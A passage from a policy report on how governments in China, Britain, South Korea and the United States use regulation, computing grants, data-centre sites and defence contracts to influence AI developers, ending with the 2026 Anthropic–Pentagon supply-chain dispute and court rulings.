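The binding duties on Chinese AI companies come from general regulation. The law firm HSF Kramer lists rules on recommendation algorithms (issued in December 2021), on deepfakes and other synthetic media (November 2022) and on generative AI (July 2023). Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI took effect in January 2026.

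The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion or mobilise people. MERICS calls this a "de-facto licensing regime". The generative AI rules don't apply to a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use a very capable model internally, the situation that worried Stix and colleagues, without having to pass the assessment.

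Much of the detail is in technical standards from a committee called TC260. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) describes how TC260 turns the regulator's policies into requirements that the regulator then enforces. TC260's basic security standard for generative AI covers 31 risks in five groups. The first is violations of "core socialist values", and the others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Developers have to show that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

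Some of this is safety in the ordinary sense, such as ensuring that medical chatbots give patients accurate answers. But much of it is content control, which protects the Communist Party from criticism. A model could become very good at avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be useful to a hacker. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the party's information controls are embedded in Chinese models and spread abroad with them. Outsiders can't easily separate the two aims by looking at enforcement, because the Cyberspace Administration is both a party body and a state agency. Cory finds no reliable way to tell whether a given decision reflects regulation, party direction or both.

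Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to extreme risks. TC260 published an AI safety framework in 2024 and has since updated it twice. In September 2026, the regulator warned about loss of control over AI and about AI-enabled biological threats, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. It is less clear that companies must do much about either risk. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report covered by *AI Safety in China*. It also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against misuse. CAICT is running further safety assessments in 2026, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register, not an order.

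### The industry's own promises

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). This voluntary document is the closest Chinese equivalent to the safety obligations discussed in the West. The companies promised to put a named leader in charge of safety, have specialists attack their models before each release or update, and protect their training data. They also promised to prepare for security incidents, disclose what their models can and can't do, and research the risks of newer systems such as agents.

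Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the text very similar to the commitments that mostly Western developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The largest difference is that the Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines, or levels of risk that a model should not exceed, and to plan what they would do if a model exceeded them. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

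The alliance has no stated penalty for breaking the promises, but it works under the industry ministry's guidance. An earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so signatories have some reason to expect that these promises will also become law. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged compliance weak in October 2025, although DeepSeek and other signatories had disclosed that July how they were carrying out the commitments. Those disclosures are useful but self-reported.

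### Whether favoured firms get different treatment

Formally, members of the national team have the same duties as their competitors, because the regulations apply to types of service, such as recommendation feeds and public chatbots, whoever runs them. Baidu, one of the original four members, announced its ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but had to wait until August for permission to release it. The regulator approved ten other models that month, including some from startups that had never belonged to the team, such as Zhipu and Baichuan.

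The voluntary commitments show no clear difference between members and non-members either. Eight of the 17 signatories were team members, and the rest included DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant. Seven of the team's 15 members did not sign, so membership evidently did not require signing. Members' only additional duty came from the sentence about responsible AI in the 2019 guidance.

Enforcement could still differ. Cory cites research that found some of the regulator's city branches prioritized surveillance, while others prioritized the local digital economy. A branch focused on the digital economy might well be lenient with the city's largest AI company. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens, so the evidence shows at most that the duties are equal in law.

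### What the state offers and demands in 2026

China now supports many AI companies outside the original team. Singer reports that the government has announced an AI investment fund of $8.2 billion. Several local governments also issue vouchers that typically cover 10% to 30% of the computing power an organisation buys, up to a yearly limit of between 1 million and 10 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million). MERICS, which compiled these figures, mentions no safety duty attached to the vouchers, and they are too small to pay for an expensive one.

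The state's demands on AI companies have grown faster than what it gives them, and they mostly concern keeping technology, people and ownership in China. Since the beginning of 2026, the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to go abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg. The same article reports that the government made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company, and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology. Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026) reports that new exit rules in September let officials stop engineers, founders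 and specialists from leaving.

Officials have also begun to control how models leave the country. In July, they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best models, to protect national security and keep control over advanced technology, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but running the models on servers abroad would face closer oversight. Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration that lets them release models openly and license them overseas.

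This registration could become an important safety check. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company publishes them, so tests for dangerous abilities need to happen before release. The government could refuse to register a model until an outside laboratory had finished these tests. So far, though, the stated concern is where the technology goes, and the models worth keeping at home for commercial reasons may not be the ones that are dangerous to publish.

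Under these restrictions, a developer can't easily sell itself to a foreign buyer, move its staff or license its models abroad, so it has to accept more or less whatever terms Beijing sets. But the restrictions may also lead talented engineers to leave China early in their careers, before the state considers them important enough to stop.

### Ant, Didi and the threat of withdrawal

China's best-known punishments of technology companies suggest that the state will accept large losses to enforce its wishes. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. In early November, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest share offering in history. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, which Beraja and colleagues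 describe as detention. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. It soon ordered app stores to remove the app, and in 2022 it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. Didi withdrew from the New York exchange, and its app did not return to Chinese stores until January 2023.

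Ant and Didi were not on the national team, but membership did little to protect the companies that were. Alibaba was one of the original four members. TAL, the member for education, lost most of its main business in July 2021, when the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. A Chinese AI company therefore has good reason to believe that the state can hurt it badly, even if it holds an official title.

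It has less reason to expect this over a missed safety test. The government acted against Ant after a dispute over financial regulation and a public insult, against Didi over data and a foreign listing, and against TAL over education policy. In each case it used its control over permission to do business, and that permission is worth far more to a company than a dataset. The Ant case also looks partly like political coercion, since the founder's speech came just before the punishment, although regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending. Executives could reasonably conclude that they should avoid embarrassing the party, rather than that they should test their models more carefully.

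The punishments may even have made safety enforcement harder. Singer links the government's reluctance to impose red lines on AI to worries about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Chinese leaders now want these companies to compete with American ones, so they would lose more by stopping a leading developer than they would have in 2021. But the government still investigates AI companies. In September 2026, according to InternetUA, the Cyberspace Administration was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. That inquiry also seems to be about data leaving the country.

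On a less flattering reading, the champions influence the state. DigiChina calls the team's members "de facto architects" of standards in their fields, because smaller companies build on their platforms and regulators work with them on rules for sharing data. Under the 2019 guidance, the experts who judge new applicants can include people who run existing platforms, and the ministry in principle approves only one platform per field. The state also depends on some of these firms. Beraja and colleagues suggest that it may be better able to commit to respecting developers' property because it continues to want AI for political control and so needs them to keep innovating. The same need would make it reluctant to shut down a supplier for poor safety work.

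Industry does appear to influence the rules. When China finalized its regulations on AI companions in 2026, it dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But it also tightened protections for children and banned virtual partners for minors, which is hard to call regulatory capture. Regulators everywhere remove unworkable provisions from drafts, and dropping these requirements helped the whole industry, not just the national team.

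The leadership of TC260's new working group on AI safety is also evidence against capture. According to AI Safety in China, the group's chair directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, from a research institute of the police ministry, and from two other cybersecurity bodies. No company holds a leading post, though company engineers may still do much of the drafting. The champions probably have the most influence over technical matters such as data formats and interfaces, and much less over anything party leaders consider a security matter.

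China's government thus has more leverage over AI companies than most governments have, but it has used little of it to make frontier models safer. It could start with the approvals it already controls, for example by refusing to register a chatbot for public use until its developer has shown that the model would not help someone make a biological weapon.

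## Computing power and data-centre sites: Britain, South Korea and the United States

China's government gets most of its leverage over AI companies from its power to stop them doing business. Britain has much less power over the leading developers, most of which are American, but it owns computers that smaller companies and universities need. It gives them access through the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers that opened in July 2025.

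### How Britain shares out its supercomputers

The largest machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for applications issued by UKRI, the national research funder. Its original partner was Dawn at Cambridge. A £36 million investment was meant to increase capacity there sixfold by spring 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*. A newer machine called Zenith has since replaced Dawn. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised to make the whole network 20 times larger by 2030.

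Officials award most of this computing power in GPU hours, each of which is one hour's use of one AI processor. Small firms that need a little computing power quickly can use the route described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered much larger awards, and its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered credits with commercial providers. A fourth route, through the government's Sovereign AI fund, is for start-ups that ministers hope will become important companies.

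| Route | Who can apply | Largest award | How officials choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 GPU hours, plus a possible 50% top-up | A quick review by officials, with access within two weeks |
| Open access | Universities, companies, public bodies | 1.4 million GPU hours | Applicants score one another, then a partial lottery |
| Cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized firms | £400,000 of cloud computing | Scores, then a ballot if too many apply |
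| Sovereign AI | Start-ups doing AI research in Britain | 1 million GPU hours | Officials judge strategic value, quality, growth prospects and need |

In the open access call, UKRI first checked that each proposal was eligible. Each applicant then reviewed up to five proposals from a separate pool, so that a harsh score couldn't improve the reviewer's own chances. Reviewers judged whether a project fitted national priorities such as fusion or medical research, how ambitious it was, and whether it needed more computing power. The fourth criterion was "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers and allocated about 8 million GPU hours, starting with the top tier and using a partial lottery where necessary.

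The ethics criterion seems to be a recent addition. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a pilot call for academics, had almost the same first three criteria but none on ethics. The new criterion lets reviewers mark down a careless proposal, but it has no separate pass mark, and a reviewer who works on fusion may know little about the risks of AI models.

### The Sovereign AI package

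The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which the government launched in April 2026. The fund buys shares in start-ups, as a venture capital firm would, and can also provide up to 1 million GPU hours. Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day, with the first ten visas free. Officials help them find public data, deal with regulators and sell to the government.

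The first investment went to Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other start-ups received computing time. In November 2026, Potential Sciences, a chemistry company, received both investment and computing time (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026).

The fund also runs a £180 million procurement scheme. Its contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*. The first two winners, named in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), were Arondite (£3.1 million) and Doubleword (£2 million). Arondite will build software that lets the armed forces swap one company's AI model for another's without replacing the underlying systems. That should make it easier for the Ministry of Defence to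 drop a supplier that breaks its promises, which may strengthen the government's bargaining power more than any condition in the contract.

In three months, the fund received over 200 applications from start-ups for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). If every chip in Isambard-AI ran without a break, the machine would supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year, so the applicants had asked for roughly 17 months of its full capacity, which they would have to share with other users. The government responded by doubling the computing power reserved for these start-ups. With so many applicants, it could also turn away any company that refused a safety test and still keep the machine busy.

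### What users have to accept

Everyone who uses Isambard-AI accepts the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which form a contract with the user's employer. The university requires users to:

- obey the EU AI Act where it applies, any British AI laws, and government guidance on AI
- obey export controls and the National Security and Investment Act, and answer due diligence questions accurately
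- send and receive data only from approved locations, and keep their accounts secure
- comply with subsidy law and share useful results with the public
- make no commercial use of the machine

The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* require ethical approval where it is needed to set up and run the machine, but this requirement does not cover users' own research projects. The terms list AI safety research first among the machine's purposes.

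None of these conditions requires a user to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights after training, report incidents or let the government's AI testers examine it. A promise to obey the law adds little because users must obey it anyway, but it lets the university cut off a user without first going to court.

The university has good tools to enforce a safety duty if it ever adds one. It can demand information about a user's data and results, stop a program while it is running, suspend access, and close accounts after a serious breach. It can also change the terms by posting a new version on its website. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* says that staff will report crimes to the police where appropriate. For now, the staff use these powers mainly to protect the computer and its other users. In the cloud pilot too, the most severe penalty, possible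 imprisonment, is for breaking the service's security procedures.

The ban on commercial use is harder to interpret, because Rapid Access exists to help firms develop products before launch and the Sovereign AI fund wants its start-ups to sell things. The university may allow research on a future product but not sales, or these start-ups may sign different terms. A firm that plans to profit from a model can't easily tell from the published wording what it has promised.

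Subsidy law requires firms to pay part of a project's costs themselves. In the open access call, computing time could make up at most 45% of a small company's project costs if the company was developing a product, and at most 70% if it was doing earlier research. To receive an award worth £2 million, the company would therefore have to spend at least £2.4 million of its own on product development, or about £860,000 on earlier research. This makes the award less valuable to the company, so the government can attach less of a safety duty before the company would turn the award down.

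The Sovereign AI fund asks for even less on safety. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, companies undergo background checks and must obey the law, including copyright law. None of the four selection criteria concerns safety. In return for support, several of the first six recipients gave the government the right to be offered a future investment before other investors. In Mazzucato and Rodrik's terms, this right is closer to profit-sharing than to directionality, and it may give the government a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to supervise.

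One of the fund's four procurement challenges deals with safety, paying companies to develop ways to control the risks of AI agents, including cyberattacks. This could produce useful tools, but it is an ordinary purchase, and the winners of the other three challenges don't have to use them.

### What a million GPU hours can train

We can estimate how much a Sovereign AI award is worth to a developer by counting arithmetic operations. A chip of the kind in Isambard-AI can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. In practice, a large training run might achieve 40% of that. One million GPU hours then give

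10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

South Korea's AI law imposes extra safety duties on models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The award would cover about 1.4% of a training run that size, so a developer would need about 70 awards to reach the threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the award would cover about 14% of that.

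The answer depends on the kind of arithmetic. The government rates the whole network at 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 billion billion operations a second. This is nearly four times as much per chip as the figure used here, because it counts simpler arithmetic at its theoretical peak. A developer that trained in a simpler format might double the useful work from an award, but would still get less than 3% of the computing needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

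If a GPU hour costs £2 to rent, a full award is worth £2 million. That would cover about five hours of delay for the developer in the earlier example, which loses $400 million for every month a release is delayed. Frontier developers can also get far more computing power elsewhere. The roadmap notes that large cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025, while Britain planned to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. Even if one frontier developer had all of Isambard-AI for a year, it would get only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so it has little reason to accept an expensive duty in exchange for a share of the machine.

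A start-up or a university laboratory may need the same award to run a project at all. A £50,000 test would be a small price for £2 million of computing, and without the award the applicant would have to raise the money from investors.

Some of these small projects deserve a test, because AI models for biology can be powerful at a modest size. Two of the first six recipients, Prima Mente and Twig Bio, build such models. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the American non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and one Sovereign AI award would have covered about two-thirds of that computation. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses. The British government could require similar precautions from the biology companies it supports. The public has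 no way to check what precautions these companies take, though nothing suggests that they are careless.

Timing matters here, as it did with Chinese police data, because a start-up keeps its model after the award ends. Officials should require any test before they release the last of the GPU hours. UKRI already limits how quickly projects can use their hours and reserves the right to pause access for urgent national needs, so it could probably do this with few new procedures. The prospect of further help also gives officials some leverage. Doubleword received computing time in April 2026 and a government contract in December, and a company hoping for similar help has good reason to keep its promises.

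### How Britain got access to frontier models

Britain obtained its best access to frontier models without trading computing power for it. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

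These were political promises, with no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for failing to do so. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases and published the results. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

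The developers got free testing from specialists, some of whom could draw on government knowledge of weapons and hacking. The developers could also tell customers that an outside body had examined their models. They had a reason to make voluntary testing look successful, because Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

The roadmap guarantees the institute dedicated public computing capacity for evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses. Britain probably gains more influence over frontier developers by giving GPU hours to its own testers than by offering those hours to the developers, because a company benefits more from sharing a model early if the testers can find problems it missed.

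The government then signed broader agreements with individual developers. In February 2025, it agreed with Anthropic to explore using the company's Claude model in public services. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* also covers scientific research, support for start-ups, the security of AI supply chains, and data from Anthropic on how people use its models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed that July, deals more directly with safety. It commits both sides to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards.

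Both memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding". If OpenAI stopped sharing information, the government could complain in public or pass a law, but it couldn't sue. The OpenAI memorandum also leaves future procurement decisions open, so the government neither promised the company contracts nor threatened to withhold them. This is probably sensible, since rivals would have grounds to object if a company could win public work by signing a memorandum. It also means the agreement doesn't make any privilege conditional on safety.

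The technology department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. Britain also had aims other than safety. The roadmap describes partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere as a way to gain a "stake" in frontier AI and keep important companies invested in the country. The government is badly placed to threaten companies it is trying to attract.

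The Sovereign AI fund's *Request for Founders* argues that Britain doesn't need to build every model and could instead define the conditions under which people trust them, which it calls "a different kind of leverage". This could work if large buyers refuse models that fail British tests. The National Health Service, for example, could buy only models that pass a test by the AI Security Institute. Without such buyers, a developer could ignore a British standard as easily as an offer of GPU hours.

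### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea gives computing power to a few companies and makes them compete to keep it. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage led the teams. The ministry offered processors, data and help with hiring, and set them a target of matching 95% of leading foreign models' performance. It planned to assess the teams about every six months until two remained.

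This design solves a problem with the British awards. A Korean team receives its support in instalments and must earn each new one, so the ministry keeps its leverage after the first model is finished. The ministry can also drop a team without ending the programme.

In the first assessment, in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Safety was not a separate category. Any safety questions in the benchmarks or the expert review would have counted like any others, so a team could have made up for unsafe answers by doing better in mathematics.

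The ministry did treat one condition as a strict requirement, that Korean companies develop their models independently. It dropped Naver Cloud, whose score was high enough to stay in, because it found that the company had reused trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen for processing images. It also dropped NC AI, which had the lowest score, although it had originally planned to remove only one team.

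The decision shows that a government can enforce a condition against one of its largest technology companies, at least when experts can check the facts by examining the model. South Korea could make safety a similar requirement, for instance by dropping any team whose model helps testers plan a biological attack. A pass mark would work better than extra points, because teams that compete on performance have a strong incentive to assign their best engineers to raising the score.

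Naver's case also shows that the threat of losing processors has limited force against a company with its own data centres. Naver chose not to apply when the ministry looked for a replacement team, and losing the processors probably hurt it less than the embarrassment did.

South Korea does impose safety duties through general law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold to identify and reduce risks and to set up a system for managing safety incidents. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. As in China, companies that receive public support have the same legal duties as those that don't.

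### Land and power for frontier developers

To interest a frontier developer, a government has to offer much more than a few million GPU hours. Land with a power connection may be enough. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centres was the most direct attempt to attach safety obligations to such land. Its security and evaluation terms applied to data centres built for the most advanced models, so they would have reached the developers that the British and Korean programmes mostly miss.

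The order also set a fast schedule. Agencies were to identify sites by the end of February 2025, and the winning companies were to start building by the beginning of 2026 and have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027. But Biden signed the order six days before he left office, so the next administration would have had to do almost all the work.

President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, before any company had won a site under its terms. His replacement order still offered AI companies federal land but no longer required them to let others evaluate the models they trained there. Projects qualified mainly by size, for example with an investment of at least $500 million or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand.

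Britain offers this privilege in AI Growth Zones, where the government helps developers get land and electricity for large data centres. It wants several zones that can each supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and at least one that can supply more than a gigawatt. Its plans for the zones emphasised clean power, local jobs and research. The government did not ask companies to let the AI Security Institute test the models they train there, although a developer would find a gigawatt of electricity much harder to replace than a share of Isambard-AI.

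Signing early would help such a condition survive a change of government. If a company had signed a lease containing the safety terms in January 2025, revoking the order would not by itself have cancelled them, because a president can withdraw an order to agencies more easily than the government can change a signed contract. A British minister who wants model testing in the Growth Zones should include it in the first agreements, while companies are still competing for the sites.

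## Defence contracts: the Pentagon and the AI developers

Governments also influence AI developers by buying from them, including developers that don't need public land or computing power. In 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with four leading American developers. Within a year it was using its position as a customer to remove limits on what it could do with their models.

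### How a purchase can impose duties

A buyer can influence a supplier at several stages. Many of the examples below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

- **Eligibility.** The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. Many defence contractors also need a cybersecurity certification.
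- **Contract clauses.** The buyer can require the supplier to report incidents, keep records or accept audits. The supplier can ask for clauses too, such as limits on how the buyer uses the product.
- **Acceptance tests.** Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, its own staff and outside cloud providers test the model's security and behaviour. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
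- **Termination.** A federal agency can usually end a contract it no longer wants, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.
- **Exclusion from later work.** An agency can debar a company for fraud or for serious failures on earlier contracts, usually for up to three years. Other contractors then generally can't give the company subcontracts worth more than $45,000.

These tools work best for duties that the buyer can check on delivery, and buyers mostly use them to protect themselves. A security clearance protects the army's secrets, and an acceptance test shows whether the model can do the army's work. The army has less reason to ask whether the same model, sold to the public, could help a terrorist. It could still refuse to buy from developers that hadn't tested for this, but someone in the government would have to want that condition enough to risk losing a supplier.

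### What the Pentagon's awards were worth

OpenAI received a Pentagon agreement in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs in July. Each agreement let the Pentagon spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much.

Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so its award would have been about 1% of revenue even if the department had spent the whole $200 million in one year. For Google, whose parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, the award was financially negligible.

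In the repeated-game model, a contract worth $100 million a year gives a patient firm enough reason to comply with a duty costing at most $82 million, if half of all breaches end the contract. That is the cost of about six days of delay for the developer in the earlier example. Even this estimate is too high, because it treats all the contract's revenue as profit.

But the Pentagon also influences what other customers buy. Defence contractors build Claude into their own products, and companies with no military business may avoid a supplier that the government calls dangerous. Anthropic told the court that exclusion from federal and defence work could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year.

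### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

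Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two written limits. It could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude Gov, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company would probably have learned of it only from the press or a whistleblower.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address.

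The dispute then escalated quickly:

- **9 January 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act.
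- **26 February.** Amodei refused publicly.
- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of six months for agencies like the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company received the notice the next day.

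Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the supply-chain label implied that it was a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

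Other agencies followed the president's order within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had reserved challenges under one of the laws for the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals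 judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during the war with Iran.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
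|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first enacted in 2011 | Section 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation of information technology |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
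| Chance to respond | Too late | Fair |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. Lin read section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks and found that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. Section 4713 doesn't require an adversary, so the Pentagon had less to prove in Washington. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier nonetheless argues that the majority read section 4713 too broadly, relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described narrower threats.

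The courts also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. Lin noted that in one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals judges said a dispute over Claude's role in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had questioned that use but done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

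Lin also found serious faults in the process. The Pentagon's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. In his four-page memo, he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

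Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's main practical worry was that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. This is a reasonable fear about any AI model, but removing two clauses from a contract does not change how a model behaves. If Anthropic had signed on 27 February, the Pentagon would have had the same Claude. Government lawyers conceded in Lin's court that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that the Pentagon would worry about hidden changes whatever its contract said. Lin's account of the motive therefore seems more convincing, although the appeals court was right that Anthropic's refusal started the dispute.

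Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Where the case stands

The split rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

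Contractors may drop Claude anyway, because a company that uses it for both military and civilian work would have to keep the two apart and prove to the Pentagon that it had done so. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A narrow, lawful exclusion could therefore have some of the same effect as the broad, unlawful one.

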